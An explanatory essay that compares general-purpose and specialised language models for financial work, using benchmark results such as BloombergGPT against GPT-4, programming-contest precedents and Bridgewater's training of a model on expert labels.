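# Can general-purpose AI models replace specialised ones in finance and other regulated professions?

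## General and specialised models, and what replacing one would mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on broad data and tune them to follow instructions, without building them for any one field. They train specialised models wholly or partly on data from one field, firm or task. FinBERT, an early example that researchers still use, is a small model that classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral.

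Banks, fund managers and other regulated firms can use general or specialised models, and there are roughly three views on which they should choose. Some people expect general models to take over the specialist work. Others expect specialised models to stay better where mistakes are expensive. A third group thinks a general model is enough once a firm has connected it to specialist data and tools. Much of the disagreement is about what extra training adds to a model that has already been trained extensively, so this section starts with how training works.

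### How developers train a general model

The first and by far the largest stage is pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token a little more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this runs over billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Company filings, central bank speeches and finance textbooks are all on the web, so pretraining covers a good deal of finance before any training aimed specifically at it.

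A model that has only been pretrained treats an instruction as text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so a request to summarise a loan agreement may produce three more requests about loan agreements. Instruction tuning corrects this by continuing the next-word training on examples of requests and good answers. This stage uses far less data than pretraining. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) gives an example of about 0.6 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for pretraining.

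*Controllable AI* (2026) describes this kind of tuning as drawing out and formatting abilities the model already has, more than adding new ones. If that is right, a bank that tunes a model on a few thousand questions and answers is mostly teaching it a house style, and any knowledge the model lacks has to come from somewhere else.

Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model produces answers, each answer is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Mellum 2's developers chose a checking program because every problem in their training set had a checkable answer and a preference model would have added noise. A program can check a debt ratio much more easily than the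 judgement in a credit memo, which is one reason to expect uneven results across financial work. The method also requires a model that can already produce some reasonably good answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that had skipped the tuning stage and produced only malformed search queries. Every attempt earned the same score, so training had no better answers to reinforce.

### Ways to specialise a model

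The most ambitious way to build a specialised model is to train it from scratch on text from the field, which gives the developer control over everything, including the vocabulary. *Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (Djagba and Younoussi Saley, 2025) describes a 2020 version of FinBERT trained this way on 4.9 billion tokens of financial communication. In 2023, Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT from scratch on a far larger scale, using a mix of financial and general text.

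A cheaper method is continued pretraining, in which the developer resumes an existing model's next-word training on text from one field. A 2019 model, also named FinBERT, was made by training Google's general-purpose BERT on a further 29 million words of financial text. The quantities have since grown. *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of financial models, lists 52 billion financial tokens and 18 billion general ones for one family, Open-FinLLMs. The general text helps prevent forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it already had. *FEVO* (2025), which describes a finance model of this type, gives the usual reason for the method: a general model has covered so many fields that it recalls financial specifics poorly, so continued pretraining supplies the knowledge and later stages teach the model to reason with it.

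Fine-tuning is further training on examples of the task, and instruction tuning on financial questions is one form of it. The datasets in Chen and colleagues' survey range from 1,335 expert-written examples, used for InvestLM, to 1.5 million. A mid-sized firm can afford the computing. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) reports that tuning each of its Japanese financial models, which had 14 and 20 billion weights, took about 240 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

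Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces that cost further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. Suppose one layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and columns, about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Training changes only B and A, which together hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. A firm can keep one general model and swap add-ons for different tasks.

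The simplest specialised models are small classifiers built for a single task. BERT and its successor, Meta's RoBERTa, turn a sentence into a list of numbers, and a final layer trained on labelled examples maps that list to a category. Such a model can run on a desktop computer, but it cannot write a paragraph or hold a conversation.

### One task by every route

Investors study statements from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, for signs of where interest rates are heading. *Trillion Dollar Words* (Shah, Paturi and Chava, 2023) tests how well language models classify sentences from these statements as hawkish (signalling tighter policy, typically higher rates), dovish (signalling easier policy) or neutral. Ordinary sentiment models do badly on this test because good and bad news can both be hawkish. Under the labelling guide, for example, a sentence about rising employment is hawkish,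 and so is one about rising inflation.

The easiest way to do the task is to prompt a general model without training it. The user describes the three labels in a paragraph and adds the sentence to be labelled, as Shah and colleagues did with ChatGPT. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026) sets out a more careful version for Brazil's central bank. Its prompt defines each label, includes an instruction to treat a bare report of the rate decision as neutral, and gives three past dates as reference points, including March 2020 as strongly dovish. This approach requires an economist's time to draft the prompt and enough hand-labelled sentences to test it.

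A small classifier needs many labelled examples. For the 2023 test, two annotators independently labelled 2,379 sentences using a written guide and agreed on about nine in ten. In *Words That Unite The World*, Shah, Sukhani and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise for 25 central banks, which took 104 annotators, 25,000 sentences, a separate guide for each bank and a final review by an expert. They found that performance on this task levelled off at about 700 training sentences, so a firm that follows one central bank can use far fewer labelled sentences.

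General models now do some of this labelling too. In *LabelFusion-TS*, Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser (2026) used Gemma 4, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and train further), to label 13,017 Federal Reserve sentences. They trained a RoBERTa classifier first on those imperfect labels and then on human ones. The classifier outperformed Gemma once it had been trained on about 240 human-labelled sentences.

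Fine-tuning a large model needs much the same labels but more computing. *CB-LMs* (Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Bank for International Settlements, used about 1,000 labelled sentences to fine-tune large models, with OpenAI's tuning service for ChatGPT-3.5 and LoRA for models the researchers could run themselves. Continued pretraining uses unlabelled text instead. The study retrained BERT and RoBERTa on 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches from central banks, about three gigabytes in all. The models then still needed the labelled sentences to learn the task.

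Training a model from scratch on three gigabytes of text makes no sense, because that is somewhere under a billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what a modern general model is trained on. A developer would have to add so much ordinary text to make up the difference that the result would be another general model.

### Accuracy and the F1 score

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a test has 100 sentences, of which 20 are hawkish. A model flags 25 sentences as hawkish, of which 15 are hawkish and 10 are false alarms. It misses 5 hawkish sentences and correctly leaves the other 70 unflagged. Its accuracy is (15 + 70) / 100, or 85%.

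That sounds good until one notices that a program which never flags anything would score 80%. The F1 score is harder to flatter. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are right (15 of 25, or 0.60), with recall, the share of right items that the model flags (15 of 20, or 0.75):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The program that never flags anything gets an F1 of zero. When there are several labels, researchers compute F1 for each and average the scores, either equally or weighted by how common each label is ("weighted F1").

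*Decision Models for Financial NLP* (Liu, Huang and Yang, 2026) tested if models could use the transcript of a company's earnings call to predict whether its next quarterly profit would beat analysts' forecasts. Most companies did beat them, so always answering "beat" was 85% accurate, but its F1 score, averaged equally across the two outcomes, was only 0.46.

On the Federal Reserve sentences, the best small classifier of 2023 reached a weighted F1 of 0.72, against 0.59 for ChatGPT with a prompt alone. In the 2026 test by Schlee and colleagues, which trained on older statements and tested on later ones, the classifier scored 66.1% and Gemma 64.1%. The two tests split the data differently, so their results are only loosely comparable. With 418 test sentences, a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. The team got a clearer improvement, to 70.2%, by combining the classifier, Gemma and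 a third model that used recent interest rates and other market data.

A high score on a task like this also measures agreement with a particular labelling guide. Shah and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did better on 50 sentences from the European Central Bank than a person who had not seen the guide. A specialised classifier probably learns some of the annotators' conventions from its labels. A firm whose economists would classify the sentences differently would need its own labels.

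### Four kinds of financial work

Some financial tasks involve labelling or extracting text, such as interpreting Federal Reserve statements, tagging news by topic, and pulling names and amounts out of contracts. Most of the older tests of financial models use tasks like these, partly because the answers are easy to mark.

Answering questions from documents is more demanding. To say how a bank's capital ratio changed over two years, a model has to find the right pages, read the tables and do the arithmetic. Multi-step analysis combines many such steps. For example, an analyst might gather filings, build a valuation in a spreadsheet and write up the conclusion. An early mistake can make all the later work wrong, and a single score is little help in finding where the work went wrong.

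Other decisions are based on records or prices. Whether to approve a loan, block a card payment or buy a share depends on what happens next, and the answer may not be in any text. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model, on both classifying text and predicting share prices. It put sentences into the right environmental, social or governance category 94% of the time. When asked to predict from social media posts whether a share would rise or fall the next day, it did about as well as chance, as did a simple baseline built on FinBERT.

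A model's result on one kind of work is therefore little evidence of how it will do on others, even if the model is specialised. Djagba and Younoussi Saley found that FinMA, a financial model built on Meta's Llama, did well at sentiment analysis and classification but struggled with numerical reasoning and summaries.

### What "replace" can mean

People who say that general models will replace specialised ones may mean that general models score higher on a test. This is the easiest claim to check, but the result can depend on the test. Gambacorta and colleagues found that their retrained RoBERTa beat GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest general models, at labelling single sentences. On short news summaries about US monetary policy, where training examples were scarcer, GPT-4 Turbo got 80% right without training on the task, and the best retrained RoBERTa got 65%.

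They may instead mean that a general model is good enough to deploy. That depends on whether it meets the requirements of the job, which even the model with the higher test score can fail to do. The same study warned that using the largest models raised problems of confidentiality, transparency, replicability and cost for central banks. Regulated firms must also validate a model, which means testing and documenting it before and during use. A model with a lower score can still be good enough. For example, a fund that wants a rough index of tone across thousands of speeches may not care about a two-point difference in F1.

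In the remaining, economic sense of replacement, specialised training may still improve a model, but by too little to justify the cost. A classifier may need weeks of annotation to gain a few points of accuracy, while anyone can rewrite a prompt in an hour. Liu and colleagues paid roughly two to five cents per thousand English sentences for GPT-6 Luna's labels. On three tasks for which a ready-made FinBERT classifier existed, however, the classifier was 5 to 14 points more accurate than the general-purpose alternatives they tried. For sufficiently important work, a gap of that size could justify the cost of a lot of annotation.

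Most of the dispute is about this last meaning, because most specialised models are now made from general ones. Chen and colleagues tabulate the training of sixteen financial models. Thirteen start from a named general model, two do not disclose a starting point, and they describe only BloombergGPT as trained from scratch. The useful test is therefore a same-base comparison, which compares a specialised model with the model it was made from (its base model). Comparing it with a different general model mixes the effect of the extra training with every other difference between the two.

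Gambacorta and colleagues made several such comparisons, with mixed results. After continued pretraining, RoBERTa could fill in the missing word in about 90 of 100 central bank idioms, up from 60. But its accuracy on Federal Reserve sentences rose only from 81% to 84%, and BERT showed no clear gain from the same training. Fine-tuning raised ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy from 56% to 88% on a single split of the data. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, started at 71% and reached 81% without any additional training when its prompt included a few similar labelled sentences. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), which introduces a family of financial models built on general ones, suggests that adapting models by its own method may become harder as base models grow stronger.

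## The case that general models will take over specialist work

People who expect general models to take over specialist work think a general model will usually overtake a specialised one within a few years, however large the specialised model's initial lead. They often point to chess programs and speech recognition, where something similar happened decades ago.

### Why scale favours general models

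The argument starts from the idea that skills transfer between fields. An analyst reading a company's annual report must find figures in tables, do arithmetic and keep track of what each question refers to. Other fields use these skills too, so a model that improves at them by training on mathematics or programming should also get better at reading annual reports.

OpenAI's contest results are some evidence that a model's skill in one field can transfer to another. In 2025 its system finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school students. The Decoder reported that the company had trained no model for the event, and that the strongest model in the system was the one that had just reached gold-medal standard in the mathematics olympiad. That September, OpenAI's general models solved all twelve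 problems from the world finals of the main university programming contest, one more than the best human team, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) quotes. But mathematics and programming are closely related, and work on a loan agreement is fairly different from both.

A general model has customers in every industry, so its developer can afford far more computing power and data than a developer who sells only to banks. If models keep improving as both increase, the general model should eventually do better even on financial text. It should also improve in every field at once. OpenAI, for example, claims that a single model, GPT-6 Astra, leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. A bank with ten specialised models would have to rebuild all ten to keep up. Where ordinary training data covers a profession poorly, a rich laboratory can hire members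 of that profession to supply what is missing.

The best-known version of the argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that methods exploiting growing computing power beat those relying on human knowledge of the subject. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to put their understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems designed around words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but argues that progress then levels off while computing keeps getting cheaper.

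The systems that lost in these examples mostly relied on knowledge that people had written in by hand. A specialised language model learns from data, as a general one does, and Sutton counts learning from huge training sets among the winning methods. His essay is an argument against financial training only if we also assume that text from a single field will always be a small part of what a general laboratory can use. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the history of chess.

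### How a general model overtook a contest specialist

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) offers a closer precedent. It compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with the general models that came before and after it. The earlier model, o1, had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. To build o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems and added a procedure that engineers had designed for the contest.

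The procedure split each problem into its separately scored parts, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each. The system then ran the candidates on generated test inputs, grouped those with identical outputs, and ranked the groups to choose the 50 submissions the rules allowed.

On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 earned a rating of 1673. The extra training raised it to 1807, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, which is better than about 98% of competitors. Specialisation was therefore a large improvement over the base model, and most of the gain came from the hand-built part. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, later reached 2724 without the procedure.

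The same thing happened on the IOI problems. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, sampled about a thousand programs for each, and submitted the 50 on which the model had done the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of roughly 360. It had learned some of the engineers' tricks through training. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the two outputs. The contest took place after the cut-off for o3's training data, and OpenAI searched that data for the problems, so leaked questions probably don't explain the score.

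This is close to the pattern Sutton describes. But o3 had also received more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of being general from the benefit of more training. o3 made the engineers' selection procedure unnecessary, but practice on programming problems may have mattered as much as before. Contests also suit reinforcement learning better than most financial work does, because a program can check every contest answer.

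### BloombergGPT in March 2023

The usual example in finance is BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters that Wu, İrsoy and colleagues described in *BloombergGPT* (2023). Most of Bloomberg's uses for a language model were financial, and the team took the success of specialised models in science and medicine as evidence that "general models cannot replace them".

Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text, dating from 2007 to 2022, and 345 billion tokens of public text, and trained BloombergGPT on 569 billion of these. About 82% of the financial text came from web pages that Bloomberg had selected for their financial content. Company filings supplied 14 billion tokens, and Bloomberg's own news and analysis only 5 billion. A laboratory building general models could probably have collected much of the rest.

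The team compared BloombergGPT with three general models it could run itself. On five public financial tests, BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 out of 100, against 54.4 for BLOOM, the best of the three. BLOOM had 3.5 times as many weights and used more than twice as much computing in training. Only about a third of BLOOM's training data was in English, but the result still counts against the idea that a larger training run always produces the better model.

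BloombergGPT did even better on Bloomberg's internal tests. It scored 79.6 on judging whether a news story would raise or lower investors' confidence in a company, while no other model scored above 21. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen these stories during training, though without the labels. It averaged 64.8 on finding the companies in a text and giving their stock tickers, against 58.8 for the best general model. BLOOM did slightly better than BloombergGPT when the task was only to tag people, places and organisations.

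The comparison did not include ChatGPT, or GPT-4, which OpenAI released that same month.

### GPT-4 on eight financial tests

A few months later, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan filled that gap. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested both OpenAI models on eight public datasets, including five for which BloombergGPT's team had published scores. For each dataset, they also listed a strong model trained for that task.

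| Dataset | Task | Test items | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | Sentiment of news sentences | 970 | 86 | 51 | 84 (FinBERT) |
| FiQA | Sentiment towards a particular target | 223 | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 (RoBERTa) |
| TweetFinSent | Mood of tweets about a share | 996 | 72.1 | – | 72.0 (RoBERTa) |
| Headlines | Tagging news about gold prices | 2,114 | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 (BERT) |
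| FIN3 | Finding names in financial agreements | 98 | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 (CRF) |
| REFinD | Relations between names in company filings | 4,300 | 46.9 | – | 56.3 (LUKE) |
| FinQA | Calculations from company reports | 1,147 | 78.0 | – | 68.9 (FinQANet) |
| ConvFinQA | The same, over several linked questions | 421 | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 (FinQANet) |

The last two rows show accuracy and the others show F1, all out of 100. The GPT-4 column shows the model's best result with any of the prompts.

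GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five datasets they shared. It led on ConvFinQA despite taking a harder test. Bloomberg's prompt for each new question included the correct answers to the earlier ones, whereas Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own earlier answers, including any mistakes. Scores on the news-headline dataset are harder to compare, because Bloomberg's version had nine tags and the version used for GPT-4 had six.

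GPT-4 did less well against the models trained for each task. The three sentiment tests were close to ties. The one-point lead on FiQA, for instance, amounts to two or three answers out of 223. GPT-4 clearly lost on headlines, names and relations, and clearly won on the two calculation tests. The FinQANet figures may contain an error, since *InvestPhilBench* (Chen and Qu, 2026) gives 61.2 as that model's score on FinQA, while Li and colleagues give the same number for ConvFinQA. GPT-4's best results are higher than either figure, but well below those of the financial professionals, who got about 90% on both tests.

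The improvement from ChatGPT to GPT-4 probably supports the scaling argument better than the comparison with BloombergGPT does. The best score rose from 74.8 to 86.0 for classifying headlines, from 29.5 to 46.9 for identifying relations and from 63.9 to 78.0 on FinQA. A bank using ChatGPT for all three tasks could have made these gains by switching to GPT-4. The best score for finding names rose much less, from 51.5 to 56.7.

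### Why GPT-4 won some tests and lost others

The tests that GPT-4 lost depend heavily on labelling conventions. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented headline: "Bloomberg: Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter and comments on China". An annotator has to decide whether to tag Bloomberg, which is only the source of the story, and whether to include "Mr." in the person's name. Twitter could be an organisation or a product, and China could be a place or, since the comments may concern its government, an organisation. Each of these choices is reasonable, so a model can't reliably match the annotators' labels unless it is given their conventions.

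A conditional random field (CRF), a much older and simpler statistical method than a language model, scored highest on the names test. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements from the same collection, but 17.2 after training on a standard collection of general text. A CRF has almost no built-in knowledge of finance, so its advantage must have come from labelled examples of the right kind of document.

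Financial pretraining does not seem to have helped BloombergGPT on this test, despite its small lead over GPT-4. GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion weights, scored 61.0, slightly more than BloombergGPT. For the headlines, BERT had been trained on thousands of examples with the same tags, while GPT-4 was given at most five in its prompt.

Calculation questions involve fewer conventions to learn and more steps to get right, because the answer follows from the document and ordinary arithmetic. GPT-4's accuracy on FinQA rose from 68.8% to 78.0% when the prompt required it to write out its reasoning first. ChatGPT did worse than FinQANet overall when it answered directly, but it did better on questions with more than two steps, at 32% against 23%. Li and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences helps a model answer questions but was not designed to improve labelling. The same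 division appears with FinMA, which beat GPT-4 on simpler financial tasks but did worse on complex reasoning, according to Chen and Qu's summary of the original study.

An advocate of general models could argue that conventions are a temporary obstacle. A firm can put its labelling guide in the prompt, and newer models can follow a long one. Gemma nearly tied with a trained classifier on Federal Reserve sentences, which suggests that this works at least some of the time. The argument is weaker for a bank that has already labelled ten thousand documents, because a small trained model can learn from all of them, while most prompts will hold only a few.

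### Model size and leaked test questions

GPT-4's results don't show that Bloomberg wasted its financial data, because the two models differed in too many other ways. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, but Li and colleagues suspect that it was larger and that this may explain its lead. GPT-4 had also been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, while BloombergGPT had only been pretrained, and Bloomberg tested it with prompts that contained examples but no description of the task. On PhraseBank, BloombergGPT scored 51, barely above BLOOM's 50, while ChatGPT scored 79. Tuning may account for much of ChatGPT's lead over BloombergGPT. Only a comparison of models with the same base, trained with and without the financial text, could have shown how much that text helped.

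People who expect general models to win can argue that the difference in size between GPT-4 and BloombergGPT supports their case, because a company with customers in every industry can afford to train a larger model than a company that sells financial data. This argument was strong in 2023, but it is weaker now that developers can download a very large general model and specialise it. Scale is still a reason not to train a financial model from scratch, but a specialist who starts from a large general model also gets most of the benefit of scale.

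In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) further trained two of NVIDIA's general Nemotron models on solutions to 22,000 programming contest problems. With one attempt at each problem from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, the smaller model's score rose from 21.7% to 48.5%. The larger model, with 550 billion weights, improved only from 45.5% to 50.7%, partly because it received much less extra training. It made one pass through about 478,000 worked solutions, while the smaller model made three passes through 1.2 million and then had reinforcement learning too. The larger model also had less room to improve because it started with a higher score.

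Both sides can cite the later results. GLM-5.2, a general model, scored 66.0% on the same problems and beat both of the team's specialised models. When the team retrained its larger model on solutions written by GLM-5.2, the model's score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's. But that specialised model then outscored every human contestant at the 2026 IOI, with 535.4 points against 498.27 for the best of them. Its entry was unofficial but had the same limits on time and submissions. The model relied on a new selection procedure, in which it wrote at least 200 programs per problem in each of five rounds and used the scores from each round to improve the next. The run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips. Nobody ran GLM-5.2 through the same procedure during the contest, so it is hard to say how much the specialisation contributed. Eighteen months after OpenAI reported that o3 no longer needed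 a hand-built procedure, a team with a stronger model found it worthwhile to build one.

Leaked test questions may also have inflated GPT-4's 2023 financial results. Most of the eight datasets had been public for some time, PhraseBank since 2013, and Li and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4's training data included them. A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory. GPT-4 scored lowest on REFinD, the newest dataset, which would fit with its having seen the older ones, but its next lowest score was on the names test, which dates from 2015. The scores are therefore weak evidence either way. The contest results are more reliable in this respect, because the organisers wrote the problems after the models' training data ended. They show that general models really did improve at programming, but they don't show how much of GPT-4's lead in finance came from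 memorised answers.

### When laboratories buy bankers' work

The winning models may also no longer be generic. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, which are spreadsheets that project a company's results. Recruits to the project, code-named Mercury, had worked at banks including JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. By July 2026 OpenAI was also advertising for an in-house investment banking expert on a salary of about $200,000 (Hale, *OpenAI is looking for a 'Subject Matter Expert in Investment Banking'*, 2026). It developed ChatGPT for Financial Services with Morgan Stanley and Evercore, and its head of ChatGPT told reporters that the company relied on such experts to make the output usable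 (Forlini, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, 2026).

An industry now supplies this kind of labour. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and test AI models, has advertised for financial advisers and accountants at $90 to $150 an hour. According to InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026), their work includes auditing how a model builds a portfolio, assesses a client's risk tolerance and plans retirement withdrawals. Lawyers can earn more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives a rate of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Mercor took in $614 million from work in all fields in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models. These figures come from 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting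 by The Information.

Laboratories would have little reason to pay for banking skills if general training already produced them. Their spending suggests that the people training the models think transfer from other fields leaves gaps. But some of the money pays for grading answers and finding faults, which a laboratory would want however well its models had learned, so not all of the spending is evidence of missing skills.

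One version of the argument is that laboratories will add specialist data to their general models' training, making a separate financial model unnecessary. A model trained on bankers' spreadsheets, legal briefs and computer code is still general, since nobody built it for one field. A bank may not care how the model learned, and it gets the benefit without training anything. I think this is the strongest form of the argument today, but it gives up part of the original claim, because specialist data still matters and the only disagreement is over who should collect it.

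Banks can also collect examples of expert work. Mercor's fundraising documents list Citi and the investment firm Blue Owl among its customers, and the company expects AI laboratories to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. A laboratory will pay for examples of work that thousands of customers want done, such as valuing a company or preparing slides for a merger, but it has much less reason to pay for examples of how one bank classifies the clauses in its old loan agreements.

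## The case for models trained on a firm's or a field's own data

The case for specialised models rests on knowledge that AI laboratories can't buy or wouldn't bother to buy, even though they buy a great deal of expert work. Some of this knowledge is private, such as the layout of an insurer's databases or a bank's reasons for turning down past borrowers. Some is judgement that experts use every day but can't explain. Public text contains neither, so a model trained only on it will lack both, however large it is.

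Suppose two funds each mark which of the same 100 news articles are worth their analysts' time, and they disagree about 20. A general model with no information about either fund gives one answer per article, so it is wrong for one of the funds on each of those 20. Across the 200 judgments, that is an average error rate of at least 10%, even if the model interprets every article correctly. A larger model doesn't help, because it still lacks information about the funds.

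Besides a labelling guide, a firm can add relevant internal documents to the prompt, using a search step called retrieval. Written private knowledge is therefore a fairly weak reason to train a model, unless the model needs more than documentation to use a system well. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from C3 AI, a business software company whose internal type system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, the pass rate on the company's coding tests was 11%. Frontier models with agents and tools reached about 60%, but took roughly two minutes to respond.

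A better reason to train a model on a firm's or a field's own data is that it can learn judgement that experts can't put into words. An expert who can't say how she decides can't write a good prompt, but she can label a few thousand documents for a model to learn from. The most detailed evidence for this in finance comes from Bridgewater, a hedge fund.

### Bridgewater's six document tasks

In *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on six routine tasks that Bridgewater's investors do. The researchers work at the fund's AI laboratory, AIA Labs, and collaborated with Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that sells a service for training models.

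Three of the tasks are about relevance. The model decides whether a news article matters to a senior investment professional, whether a central bank document signals where interest rates are heading, and whether a research document helps answer an investor's question. In a fourth, it decides whether a research document contains one-off analysis or only recurring boilerplate, and finds the last page of any such analysis. In the other two, it finds where the boilerplate begins in a document or an email.

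Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain their decisions. They considered a *Financial Times* piece about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland irrelevant and a story about US shares falling after he threatened new tariffs on China highly relevant, although both articles are about geopolitics and finance.

When the prompt only stated each task, frontier models matched the investors' labels about half the time. Bridgewater's experts then wrote detailed instructions and redefined some of the tasks. A small company's share listing, for example, is financial news but of little interest to a fund that trades on the whole economy. The models did better when they could sort articles into three groups: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six tasks.

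| Model | Released in 2026 | Plain prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 47.2% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 50.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 47.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 48.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 45.6% | 78.0% |

The investors wanted a score of at least 80% before they would trust a system in their daily work. No frontier model reached that score, and automatic methods for improving the prompts didn't help. The team then trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion parameters. The trained model scored 84.7% and cost about a fourteenth as much per task as the frontier alternative.

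GPT-5.5, the best of the frontier models, was wrong on 21.8% of documents, while the trained model was wrong on 15.3%, a 29.8% reduction in errors. On 1,000 documents, that would mean 153 mistakes instead of 218.

The expert prompt had already raised GPT-5.5's score by almost 30 points, so the investors could put much of their judgement into words. Training a different model added another 6.5 points. The part they couldn't write down looks fairly small on these tasks, but it determined whether the investors would use the system.

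### Correcting the labels

The team first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on those labels did poorly, and when the team read the models' reasoning, they found many of the labels were wrong.

The team trained a model on the vendors' labels and had it label the same documents again. A model can usually reproduce the answers it has just learned from, so where its label differed from the vendors', either the document was difficult or the vendors' label was wrong. Investors re-examined only those documents, because having them redo everything would have been expensive.

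This method can miss consistent mistakes. If the vendors' staff had marked every small share listing as interesting, the model would have learned to do the same, and no investor would have seen those documents. A different kind of automatic check, described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in a set of database queries. About nine in ten of the errors it flagged were real, but it found only a quarter of those that human experts found.

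Wrong labels do particular damage in reinforcement learning, because the training program rewards the model for repeating them. Earlier researchers had reported that models could learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from right ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) showed that some of those "wrong" answers were right. Bridgewater AIA Labs' summary of the work, *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), gives the share as 16%. After Zhu and Kang removed the right answers, training on the remaining wrong ones left a model's average accuracy 9% lower than training on correct ones. Kang is also an author of the June study, and mathematics is very different from sorting news, but the finding helps explain why the first round of labels failed.

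### How the team trained the model

The team began with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers for each document, and the training program compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose three of eight answers match the investors' label and earn one point each. The average is 0.375, so each right answer gets 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

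GRPO produced a large improvement but left the model short of 80%. The team then changed three things.

A training program updates the model after each batch of examples. The team first compared three ways of arranging tasks across batches: finishing one task before starting the next, mixing all the tasks in every batch, and rotating through the tasks one batch at a time. Rotation worked best, with accuracy 12.1% higher than mixing.

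The team also limited how much any one token could influence an update. The answers in a batch come from a slightly older version of the model, so the program weights each token by a ratio:

w = probability under the current model / probability when the model wrote it

A token's weight in the update is its new probability divided by its old one. If the probability has risen from 1% to 10%, the weight is 10, and a few such tokens can dominate the update. A method called CISPO clips this ratio to keep it between a lower and an upper limit. The team set the two limits separately, which improved accuracy by 10.1% over the standard version.

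The other change was a penalty for drifting too far from a second model, called the teacher. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher, but only if it had just done better than any earlier version on a separate set of validation documents. Updating the teacher gave 3.1% more accuracy than keeping the untrained base model as the teacher throughout.

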